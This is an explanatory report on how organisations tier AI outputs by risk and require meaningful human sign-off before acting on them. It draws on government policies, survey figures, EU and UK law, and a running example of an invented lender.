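# Human sign-off on AI outputs by risk tier: what makes a review meaningful in corporate use

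## What a sign-off rule says and why organisations adopt one

A human sign-off rule is an internal rule that stops staff from acting on certain outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system until a named person has checked them and recorded their approval, called a sign-off. An output is anything the system produces that someone may act on, such as a text, a score, a recommendation, a piece of code or a proposed action. The rule usually requires documented human review before anyone acts on medium- or high-risk output, and lets staff use low-risk output on their own judgement.

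The problem with a sign-off rule is that a reviewer can approve an output without checking it. The record can look the same whether the reviewer examined the output or only clicked a button. An approval is a rubber stamp unless the reviewer made a check that could have led to a different result.

In an invented example, a mid-sized lender uses one language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) for three jobs. The model summarises an internal meeting, drafts a reply to a customer's complaint, and reads a loan application and recommends that the lender refuse it. The lender is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system rather than the one that built it. The consequences of a mistake differ between the three jobs. An error in the meeting summary annoys colleagues, who were probably in the room and can correct it. An error in the complaint reply may promise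 a refund that the lender does not owe, and a wrong refusal denies someone credit.

### The parts of the rule

The rule has five parts: tier, reviewer, review, record and release. The tier is a risk label that determines how much checking an output needs before use. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, advises companies to set thresholds for low, medium and high risks to guide their response. The lender might label its summary low, its complaint reply medium and its loan refusal high.

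For the loan refusal, the lender has to name a reviewer, such as a credit officer with the power to grant the loan instead. In the review, the officer opens the application, compares the income in the model's recommendation with the payslips, and checks whether the stated reasons support a refusal before approving it. The record ties the officer's name and decision to that particular recommendation. Release is when the output takes effect, in this case when the letter goes to the applicant. The rule is not binding if the lender's software sends the letter whether or not the officer has approved it.

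A lender can have all five parts in place and still get little from them. Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and considers the case instead of adopting the output by default. A credit officer who has two minutes per file, or no access to the payslips, cannot review a case meaningfully, even if the record looks complete.

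### Approving each output, monitoring, and approving a system

People often describe a sign-off rule as keeping a "human in the loop". *Define Human Oversight Points*, a guide from the industry association AI Forum New Zealand, uses the term for a person approving each decision before it takes effect. A looser arrangement is a human "on the loop", where people watch the system's behaviour and outputs in real time and step in when something looks wrong. The guide also describes a "human in command", who shapes how an organisation uses and evaluates a system over the longer run. At the lender, a person who only monitors the system may not notice a bad refusal until after the applicant has received it.

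Some organisations use "human in the loop" less strictly. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) defines it as a process in which a person actively takes part in the operation, supervision and decision-making of an automated system. That wording could cover monitoring as well as approval, so a company that promises a human in the loop may not be promising that someone will look at each output.

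Approving a system once is different from approving each of its outputs. Slides from the State of Oregon on its September 2025 guidance list both duties. The state's central IT office reviews and approves every AI system and use case in the executive branch, and a human reviews AI-generated content before use. The lender also needs both. Its risk committee may test the model on past applications and approve it for credit work, but that approval cannot show whether the model misread one applicant's payslip this morning, while an officer who sees one file at a time would find it hard to notice that the model refuses self-employed applicants too often.

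A known weakness of having a person approve each output is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. An officer who sees "refuse" before opening the file may read the file looking for reasons to refuse.

### The wording of three policies

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) explains the state's policy, which took effect on 16 June 2026. A responsible individual must confirm that the output is "factually correct" and suitable for its purpose, and must be "willing to stand behind" it. Each proposed use needs a statement of what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. For a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies any conclusions and the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts, thresholds and citations. Before release, the reviewer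 should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Higher-risk uses need concrete safeguards and a fuller account of the risks.

Oregon's record-keeping rules are looser. Agencies decide whether to keep a review log, and for many uses an existing act, such as sending a document or closing a ticket, counts as the approval. This spares staff a second form for work they already sign, but it leaves no way to tell a careful review from none. At the lender, a complaint handler who checked the refund amount and one who did not would leave the same record, a reply in the sent folder.

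Earlier guidance from the State of Oregon, since superseded, was blunter, telling staff never to use generative AI output without human review and never to use it to reach a final decision. It required an expert to vet batches of output by statistical sampling. Under the 2026 document, checking a sample may still be enough for repetitive work such as AI-assisted reading of scanned text.

The *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* sort city staff's uses of AI into two groups. Low-risk use covers internal emails, meeting summaries, first drafts and code. Medium- to high-risk use covers public-facing text, screening materials for hiring, and support for decisions on services, enforcement or eligibility. Staff must review and fact-check output in both groups, and for low-risk work the city tells them "you remain the expert reviewer". For medium- to high-risk use, staff need deep subject knowledge,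 must enter the use in a city inventory, and must notify affected people when AI contributed substantially to the work. The notice must confirm that staff reviewed the work. The city also prohibits relying on AI to make decisions without expert human review.

AAIM, an employers' association, offers private companies a template in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance, Responsible Use, and Employment Decision-Making*. The template requires all AI output to be "reviewed and verified by a qualified human" before anyone uses it or passes it on. Its terms for employment are stricter. A company whose recruiting software rejects applicants automatically must disable or constrain that feature, or add a documented human review before any adverse decision. Because vendors often switch such features on by default, the template says a company "shall not assume that human review is occurring" and must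 ask the vendor in writing what the software does. A human must also confirm any consequential or irreversible action by an AI agent, a system that can do things such as send messages or change records, before the agent carries it out.

All of these texts require some check on low-risk output, so each is stricter on paper than the usual form of the rule. For higher tiers, they require a better-qualified reviewer, more paperwork or a public notice. The texts differ more on who does the reviewing. San Francisco makes the employee who used the tool responsible, while Oregon asks agencies to specify who may review and who gives final approval, but does not require these to be different people. At the lender, depending on the rule, either the credit officer who requested a recommendation or a colleague looking at it afresh might approve it.

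They also differ on what counts as AI. Oregon's policy covers generative and agentic systems but exempts systems that use only data analytics, statistical modelling or machine learning. AAIM's definition includes any machine-based system that generates predictions, classifications or rankings. If the lender's refusal came from an older statistical credit score, a rule with Oregon's scope would not apply, even though the effect on the applicant would be the same.

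### How common the rules are, and how often people check

Few companies publish their internal rules, so most public evidence on sign-off comes from government policies, sample policies, regulators' findings and experiments. One exception is Map.ca, a small online platform. Its *AI Human Oversight Policy* lists decisions that AI may not finalise, including account suspensions, ownership disputes and child-safety issues, and requires an audit record of the human reviewer for each. Larger companies tend to describe their practice in general terms. *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026) cites the German software company SAP, which says its internal AI systems support decisions while employees keep the final judgement. An outsider cannot tell from such a description who reviews what, or what record they leave.

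The broadest count comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers public disclosures by 2,972 companies. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems; the rest either did not say or said they had none. Even among the 836 companies that reported some assessment of AI's impact, only 28.7% reported such a policy. These figures measure disclosure, and many companies surely have unpublished rules. But an oversight policy need not require anyone to approve individual outputs, so the share with a published sign-off rule is probably below 12.4%.

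Surveys of managers give a more positive picture of practice. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses for its *AI Adoption Research* (2026), carried out between February and May 2025. Among businesses using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported none. The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, and the ministry acknowledges that this method cannot detect AI tools that staff use without the company's knowledge. *The state of AI*, a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found a wider spread. Of respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its content before use, and a similar share said that employees checked 20% or less.

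Employees admit to more gaps. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, 66% said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. Desmarais (2025) put the full sample at over 48,000 people in 47 countries. The 66% includes anyone who has ever done this, so it does not contradict the British figure. A company can check most of its output even if most of its staff have skipped a check at some point. When Resume Now asked workers about their habits, a smaller share, 35%, said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. That poll covered just over 1,000 employed US adults, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), and Resume Now sells an AI résumé builder, so its figure deserves less weight than those from the larger surveys.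 None of these figures measures how often people who had to sign an approval did so without looking at the output.

The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed the lender's own industry for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 100 regulated firms responded, reporting on themselves. Some 80% had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Low autonomy may mean that a person approves each action, or only that the agent works within narrow limits. The survey also found that just 24% of firms understood their third-party AI systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. Reviewers at such firms can still check an output against the file, but they will have trouble anticipating where the system tends to go wrong.

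### Why organisations adopt the rule

The most obvious reason to adopt a sign-off rule is to catch errors. In a 2026 survey by the outsourcing company Connext Global, reported by HR Dive, 37% of respondents said that workplace AI is right without fixes most of the time, and 45% said only sometimes. Sign-off rules may also bring a commercial return. Companies that gain most from AI are more likely than others to have defined processes for deciding when a person must validate output, according to McKinsey research reported in PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be better both at defining such processes and at gaining from AI.

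Another reason is legal. Data protection rules in some jurisdictions restrict decisions about people that no human has meaningfully considered. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asks organisations for standardised review procedures, including guidelines and checklists for the people who evaluate AI output.

Organisations also want someone to answer for the result. Oregon lists clear lines of human responsibility among its policy's objectives, and AAIM bars employees from shifting responsibility for a decision to an AI tool. AAIM's template also holds a human accountable for an agent's actions even where no person reviewed the individual action, so an organisation can assign responsibility without requiring a review each time.

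Organisations also adopt sign-off rules to reassure outsiders. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reported research by the consulting firm EY in which 14% of UK respondents were comfortable with fully autonomous AI and 43% trusted companies that use AI-powered services. A visible human reviewer is one answer to that distrust, and the State of Oregon's *User disclosure* (2026) gives agencies model notices telling readers which team edited the AI's text. Insurers may want evidence about the system itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems, told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that material or high-risk deployments should end in a documented assurance conclusion specific to the deployment. The lender could not meet that request with signed loan files, because it concerns the system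 and how the lender tested it.

A single review can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose the complaint handler softens the tone of the model's reply, signs it and sends it without opening the customer's account. The customer is reassured and the lender knows whom to ask if the reply was wrong, but nobody has checked the refund. Or suppose a junior clerk reads every recommended refusal closely and spots a misread payslip, but may only pass the file along with a comment. The refusal may stand because the clerk lacks the authority that meaningful review requires. If a senior officer corrects the same mistake and approves the loan without leaving a note, the applicant gets the right decision, but the lender has nothing to show a regulator who asks months later whether anyone reviewed the case.

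## How an AI output is given a risk tier

Sign-off rules apply to outputs, but the public schemes for setting tiers mostly rate uses. A use is one job that staff do with an AI system, and each output takes the tier of the use it came from.

### What to rate, and who rates it

The lender has to rate each use of AI separately, because all three of its uses run on the same language model. With a single rating for the model, the lender would have to either send meeting summaries to a credit officer or let staff act on loan refusals unchecked. Nexacu's *AI risk assessment template*, a sample form from an Australian training company, avoids this problem by calling for a separate copy for each use.

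A company can rate the use and name a few features that move a single output up a tier, such as a refund above a set amount. This is less exact than rating every output separately, since a complaint reply that offers a £20 refund carries less risk than one that admits legal fault. But it takes less work, because somebody would have to read each reply to rate it, and by then they would have done much of the work of reviewing it.

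San José, California, rates the risk of both AI systems and the ways employees use them. Under the city's *AI Handbook* (2024), its privacy officer rates a system when a department asks to buy it, and a vendor's update can prompt another review. The city's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) cover everyday work with tools such as ChatGPT, in which employees match their caution to the risk of the task.

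Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for federal agencies, an assessing officer proposes the risk ratings and an approving officer confirms them. The assessing officer may come from the team that wants to use the AI.

### The questions

Most schemes base an output's risk tier on how bad a mistake would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could undo it. The tier also usually depends on who will see or rely on the output, how sensitive the data is, and whether the output could affect someone's rights or access to a service.

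The San José handbook combines the severity of the possible harm with whether the affected person can opt out, a less common criterion. For example, a lender's staff can ask for a meeting without an AI summary, but an applicant cannot avoid a model that the lender runs on every application. The handbook assesses harm by the type of output (a decision counts as riskier than a forecast), the level of oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effect lasts and whether it is reversible.

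For generative AI, San José asks what would happen if the information staff enter became public, and what harm could follow from using the output. Reviewing the output can reduce only the second risk. If an employee pastes a customer's bank details into an unapproved chatbot, checking the reply does not undo the disclosure. Restricting which tools staff can use works better for the first risk. The City of Boston lets staff enter any data into tools the city built, but only data of low or medium sensitivity into outside tools it has approved. It bars all other tools from city work.

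The Australian form covers eight risks, including unfair discrimination, privacy and loss of public confidence. The assessing officer rates how likely each one is and how serious its consequences would be, from "insignificant" to "severe". Relatively isolated discrimination against a small number of people is "minor", while "major" involves tangible harm to individuals and to several communities or groups. This scale suits a government judging a whole programme. At the lender, one applicant wrongly refused a mortgage would rate very low, though that person might lose a house. A company deciding which outputs need sign-off should also consider how bad a mistake would be for the person most affected.

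The Canadian federal government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is a questionnaire of around 80 questions about the business process, the data, the system's design, the algorithm and the decision. It takes at least 35 minutes to complete and produces an impact level, which determines the project's requirements under the government's directive on automated decision-making. Departments must publish the result.

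### From answers to a tier

A common way to turn answers into a tier is a grid of severity against likelihood. Suppose the lender scores each from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. It decides that a product of 1 to 3 is low risk, 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high.

The model often misreports who agreed to do what in a meeting, but these errors do little harm. It sometimes gets a complaint reply wrong, which does moderate harm. In the lender's tests, it rarely recommended a wrong refusal, but a wrong refusal does serious harm.

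| Output | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Tier from the score | Tier with a floor for credit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | 1 | 3 | 3 | Low | Low |
| Complaint reply | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium | Medium |
| Loan refusal | 3 | 1 | 3 | Low | High |

The loan refusal and the meeting summary both score 3, so staff could send refusals without review. Moving the cut-off does not help, because the two outputs would still share a tier. If a score of 3 counted as medium, the lender would have to review meeting summaries too.

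The grid is flawed because it multiplies ranks as if they were quantities. A severity of 3 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily three times as bad as a 1. To use invented but plausible figures, a garbled summary might waste £5 of a colleague's time and happen once in five meetings, an average cost of £1 per summary. A wrong refusal might cost an applicant £5,000 and happen once in a hundred refusals, an average of £50 per refusal, yet the grid gives both errors a 3.

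A grid can have the same weakness without any multiplication. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, part of a 2024 pilot of the Australian form, used a five-by-five table with a label in each cell. It rated both a severe but rare harm and an insignificant but almost certain harm as medium. Nexacu's grid is deliberately uneven, and rates a severe but rare harm as high and a negligible but near-certain one as medium.

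A floor rule fixes this more directly by setting a minimum tier for a named kind of output, whatever the grid produces. With the floor "any refusal of credit is high", the lender's three outputs get the tiers most people would give them. San José's floor for generative AI makes any use in a city process that can alter someone's rights, freedoms or access to services at least high-risk. In New South Wales, public-facing chatbots that collect sensitive personal information or influence advice are automatically high-risk, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

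Floors also spare the lender from estimating likelihood, which is often the least reliable number on the form. A company that has just bought a model does not yet know how often the model is wrong on the company's own cases. But a floor covers only what its author thought to write down. "Any refusal of credit" misses an offer at an unfairly high interest rate and a loan to someone who cannot afford the repayments. "Any output about whether, or on what terms, a person gets credit" would cover both, though it would require many more reviews.

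When a form covers several risks, someone also has to combine the ratings. Under Australia's rule, the highest rating becomes the overall rating. An average would hide one high risk among seven low ones. If officers are unsure or disagree about a rating, they must choose the higher one, and San José has a similar rule of thumb.

### What each tier triggers

In Australia, if every risk is low, the approving officer can endorse the use and the assessment ends there. If any risk is medium or high, the assessing officer must complete a fuller assessment, narrow the use until the risk is low, or drop the idea. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, a high rating also requires oversight by a board or senior executive and a review at least every 12 months. For a medium rating, agencies need only consider such oversight.

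In the 2024 pilot of the Australian government's AI assessment tool, the Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Internal review and next steps* required a legal review of any use rated medium or high risk. The version that replaced it in December 2025 only suggests that agencies consider legal advice at that point, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's introduction to the tool. A company that copied its policy from the pilot therefore has a stricter legal step than the Australian government now does. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to put the new assessment requirement into practice.

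San José does not require a full review for low-risk systems. For other systems, the department completes an impact form, the vendor supplies a fact sheet, and some proposals go to the city council. Staff may not use generative AI for high-risk work, such as evaluating job applicants, unless the IT department approves.

San Francisco has only two risk levels, so its staff have only one boundary to judge, but that boundary is unclear in places. The city lists improving language access between the public and city staff as low-risk, and translating public-facing content as medium- to high-risk. An employee translating a reply to a resident could reasonably choose either level.

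Boston publishes a list of prohibited uses of generative AI instead of sorting uses into tiers. Staff may not use it to determine who is eligible for a service or to evaluate job candidates, including by reviewing résumés, even if a person signs off on the output. The city strongly recommends that employees contact the IT department about any use its guidelines do not cover. Boston also forbids AI meeting notes unless everyone present has agreed to them. The lender's meeting summary, which is low-risk in San Francisco, would break Boston's rules without that agreement.

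Most of these triggers lead to approval of a system or use, so a company that borrows the Australian form still has to write its own rule for approving each output. San José comes closer to such a rule. Where generative AI could change someone's rights or access to services, the city advises that several people review the work thoroughly before anyone finalises a document or acts on it.

### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

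The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, assigns high-risk status by type of product or use, without a grid for companies to fill in. The high-risk category covers certain products that have their own safety rules, and a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, so a lender's credit model in the EU would start from high-risk status however rarely it made mistakes.

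The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads the list. Consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for the listed uses start to apply in December 2027.

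Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under a listed use. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so it does not affect the outcome. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company cannot cite that oversight as the reason its system is not high-risk.

A system on the list is not treated as high-risk if it meets one of four conditions, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Human involvement can help show that a task is that limited. But Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that these exceptions are narrow, and that a provider cannot claim one just by adding a human reviewer. A system that profiles people cannot use any of them. The lender's model recommends a refusal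 based on an applicant's personal finances, so its task is probably not limited enough to qualify, and it probably also profiles people.

The lender could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the model up either. If one component reads payslips, another calculates a score and a third drafts the recommendation, the Commission treats them as a single system when their joint output materially influences the decision. It also treats AI agents as a single system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

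A legal list of risk categories may not match the harm an output can cause. The Commission's draft excludes systems that assess only companies' finances from the credit category, even when the lender examines an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. But if a mistaken refusal causes the business to fail, the owner might be harmed as much as someone wrongly refused a personal loan. A lender that wants its tiers to reflect harm could set its own minimum tier for small-business loans.

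General-purpose tools are also difficult to classify, because the vendor of a language model may not have credit in mind. Under the draft, a vendor has a high-risk system if it presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thinks this may set a high bar for vendors. A vendor that clearly excludes credit work may shift the burden to the lender. The European Commission warns that a deployer who changes a system's purpose, and so makes it high-risk, can take on the legal duties of a provider.

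### Why a reviewer should not lower the tier

Some schemes lower the tier because a person is involved. The San José handbook gives a model that evaluates loan applications as an example of medium risk if human loan officers make the final decision, but lists automated acceptance or denial of loans under high risk. Western Australia's framework also takes safeguards into account, and the state government sends a project to its review board if the risk remains mid-range or higher after mitigation.

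A sign-off rule uses the risk tier to decide whether a person must review an output, so lowering the tier because a person reviews the output is circular. Suppose a lender rates its loan refusals as high-risk, and the rule therefore requires a credit officer to review them. Someone then argues that the risk is low because an officer reviews every refusal. If the lender lowers the tier for that reason, the rule no longer requires the review, and without the review the refusals are high-risk again.

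San José avoids the most serious form of this problem because its medium-risk systems can still face a full review. A lower tier also gives the lender credit for a reviewer whose work may never have been tested. If the officer approves every refusal without opening the file, the form records a lower risk even though the risk to applicants has not fallen.

In Australia's pilot, officers rated each risk after allowing for planned safeguards. They now rate inherent risk, the risk before any new safeguards, and use that rating to decide how much assessment the use needs. Later they record residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The lender can use inherent risk to decide which outputs need sign-off and residual risk to decide whether to use the model at all, two decisions that the circular version combines. Good review then lowers the residual risk but doesn't change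 which outputs need sign-off.

The Australian definition of inherent risk has a small gap because it assumes that "existing baseline or standard controls are in place". A lender that already has a sign-off rule could count it as a standard control, and the risk rating would again depend on the review it is meant to determine. It would be safer to instruct staff on the form to rate each use as though nobody will check the output.

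### How tiering goes wrong

The team that wants a tool usually understands the work best, but it also has a reason to rate the risk low. The Australian approving officer can correct a low rating, if willing to disagree with the team. San José has its privacy officer assign the rating. The Australian Capital Territory Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* does not allow one person to fill its four responsible roles, and it sends medium- and high-risk projects to an advisory group. New South Wales has replaced what it regarded as subjective self-assessment with a system that automatically identifies higher-risk projects for review. Fixed rules leave less room to understate the risk, but they still depend on a truthful description of the use.

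That description may also stop being true. The lender might approve its meeting tool for internal discussions, and a year later find staff using it to summarise calls with borrowers and pasting the summaries into credit files. The software is the same, but an error can now lead the lender to refuse someone a loan. Australian agencies must check and update their assessment of an AI use when its scope, usage or operation changes materially, and they should watch for changes made by vendors. This works only if somebody notices the change, so the lender could write the permitted purpose into the tier itself ("low, for internal meetings only") to show staff when they are going beyond it. It could also ask each team once a year what it does with the tool.

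Harm that builds up across many outputs is harder to spot. Suppose the lender's model labels incoming emails as urgent or routine. One wrong label delays an answer by a day, which is clearly a low risk. But if the model tends to label emails in imperfect English as routine, thousands of customers wait longer than others, and the delays fall largely on the same group. A reviewer looking at one label would see nothing wrong. The Australian consequence scale looks too lenient for a single mortgage applicant, but it is the better guide here because it distinguishes isolated from systemic discrimination. The lender can cover both problems by asking how bad one mistake would be for the worst-affected person, and how bad it would be if the model made the same mistake all year. The more serious answer determines the tier. If that is the second answer, the lender also needs to check the pattern of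 outputs periodically.

Everything that is neither trivial nor alarming tends to end up in the middle tier. In the Australian pilot's table, 11 of the 25 cells were medium, more than were low or high. This can cause confusion. San José's generative AI guidelines, for example, list drafting public memos, procurement documents, social media posts and job advertisements as mid-risk uses, but then describe each of them in the text as high-risk. The city relabelled its categories in April 2025 to match the handbook, which may explain the mismatch. High-risk uses need the IT department's approval, so an employee with a job advertisement to write cannot tell from the guidelines whether to ask for it.

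Sending doubtful cases to the higher tier settles individual disputes but does not define the medium tier. That tier needs its own examples and its own review requirement. At the lender, the employee who used the tool could check low-tier outputs, a trained colleague could approve medium-tier outputs, and an officer with power over the outcome could review high-tier outputs against the original file. If the lender cannot find a distinct requirement for the medium tier, it should use two tiers, as San Francisco did.

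### The case for a simple scheme

Each of these remedies adds a question, a form or another person, and staff may avoid a scheme that takes too long. In the Australian pilot, which ran from September to November 2024, volunteers from 21 agencies reported assessing 43 uses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Twenty-two of these, about half, were low-risk and needed only the short first stage. Fourteen went further, but the agencies did not complete the full assessment for any of them during the pilot. The agencies did not say what kind of assessment they had carried out for the other seven. The unfinished forms do not prove that the long version was unworkable, because the pilot lasted only three months.

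New South Wales promotes the speed of its new system, which its AI office says cuts an assessment from days to less than 30 minutes. San José says it designed its risk analysis to suit the city's limited capacity. Canada's 80 questions may be reasonable for a government programme that will make decisions about many people, but they would be far too many for an employee who wants to summarise a meeting.

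A short scheme is less accurate than a long one, because it will put some harmless outputs in too high a tier, which wastes reviewers' time, and will miss harms that a longer form might have found. But employees can apply it without help, and a manager can quickly see whether they did. A long form is harder to apply and check, and it loses its extra accuracy if employees fill it in carelessly.

The lender could assign tiers by asking two questions in order. If the output affects whether, or on what terms, someone gets credit, a job or money they are owed, it is high-tier. If not, but it will go outside the company or change a customer's record, it is medium. Everything else is low, unless the same mistake repeated all year would do serious harm. The exact wording of the questions matters for outputs such as the complaint reply. A reply about rude service is medium, but one that turns down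 a refund is high because the customer may be owed the money. If that is stricter than the lender intended, it can set an amount below which a refund stays in the medium tier.

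## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Human review serves different purposes under different laws. Under UK and EU law and California's privacy rules, a decision that gets a real human review can fall outside the special rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, a company will have to provide a review when someone who has received a bad outcome asks for one. California employers will need a person to corroborate certain AI outputs before they discipline or dismiss anyone because of them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design and staff high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. If the lender's credit officer made the same check on files from applicants in London, Berlin and Denver, the legal effect would differ.

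### The UK: review that takes a decision outside the rules

UK data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made with no meaningful human involvement. The rules apply only when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Since 5 February 2026, UK companies may usually make such decisions if they have safeguards in place. The earlier rule was closer to a ban with exceptions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The company must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention when they ask. Stricter conditions apply if the decision rests even partly on sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. A payslip can show union subscriptions, so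 the lender would need to make sure its model does not use them.

The lender can automate refusals and provide these safeguards, or it can have an officer review each refusal. The safeguards do not apply if the review is meaningful, because the refusal is then not solely automated. If the officer only clicks a button, the refusal is still solely automated, whatever the record shows, and the lender breaks the law unless it has the safeguards in place. A lender that wrongly believes it has human review is unlikely to have set them up, so a token review can leave it in a worse legal position than open automation.

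The data protection regulator published draft criteria for meaningful involvement on 31 March 2026, in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a stage when doing so can affect the result;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
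- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks as a substitute, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If the lender's officer reads one refusal in ten, the other nine are solely automated.

The review must also come before the company applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. That later review does not make the original decision a human one. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as meaningful involvement either.

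Companies should keep a record of how the person was involved. A name and a timestamp would show only that someone was present.

Some automatic steps fall outside the rules because the system makes no judgement. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept and lets software apply the rule. The lender could probably reject applicants under 18 automatically on the same basis. That reasoning doesn't apply when its model reads payslips and recommends a refusal, because the model is evaluating personal information.

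The five criteria are still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO scheduled the final version for winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, and the final text does not appear to have come out by early December. However, the statutory test is already in force, and token involvement did not count under the ICO's earlier guidance either.

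### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO has examined how employers apply this test in hiring. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) puts the number at over 30 and says they took part voluntarily.

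The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the inquiry's report, presents evidence against most of these employers' belief that their tools only supported human decisions. The tools typically analysed a candidate's written application or skills test and scored how well the candidate suited the job. Employers required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who went on to the next stage. The employers took this as proof of human involvement, but they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

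In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is told in training to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager made each one by hand.

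One hiring round can therefore include a hire that had human review and a rejection that did not, even though the same manager clicked on both. An employer that tested its process by looking only at the people it hired would miss the unreviewed rejections.

The lender's officers may have a similar habit. A bad loan costs the lender money and someone will ask who approved it, whereas a wrongly refused applicant usually just goes away. Officers therefore have a reason to check recommended approvals closely and accept recommended refusals with little scrutiny, even though the rules are meant to prevent wrongful refusals.

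The inquiry is too small to show how common the problem is. It covered only employers willing to talk to the regulator, and those with more to hide probably stayed away, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

The ICO allows employers to keep using the tools if they either provide meaningful human involvement in the decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards. In its example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each person.

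### The EU: Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), EU data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

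The authorities' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". So if the lender's officer rubber-stamps a refusal in Berlin, the lender needs one of the three exceptions. It could argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, but a lender that already employs officers to decide such applications would struggle to make that case.

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time.

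After SCHUFA, a human signature does not settle whether a decision is solely automated. If the lender bought its recommendations from an outside company and its officers nearly always followed them, that company might itself be making automated decisions. The judgment did not concern a lender that both produces the recommendation and signs it off, but a regulator could apply similar reasoning there by examining how much the officer's decision depends on the model.

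In February 2025 the same court ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. A company that considers this information a trade secret must put that claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer. The lender must therefore be able to explain its model's refusals to applicants, and an officer without that explanation would struggle to challenge the model.

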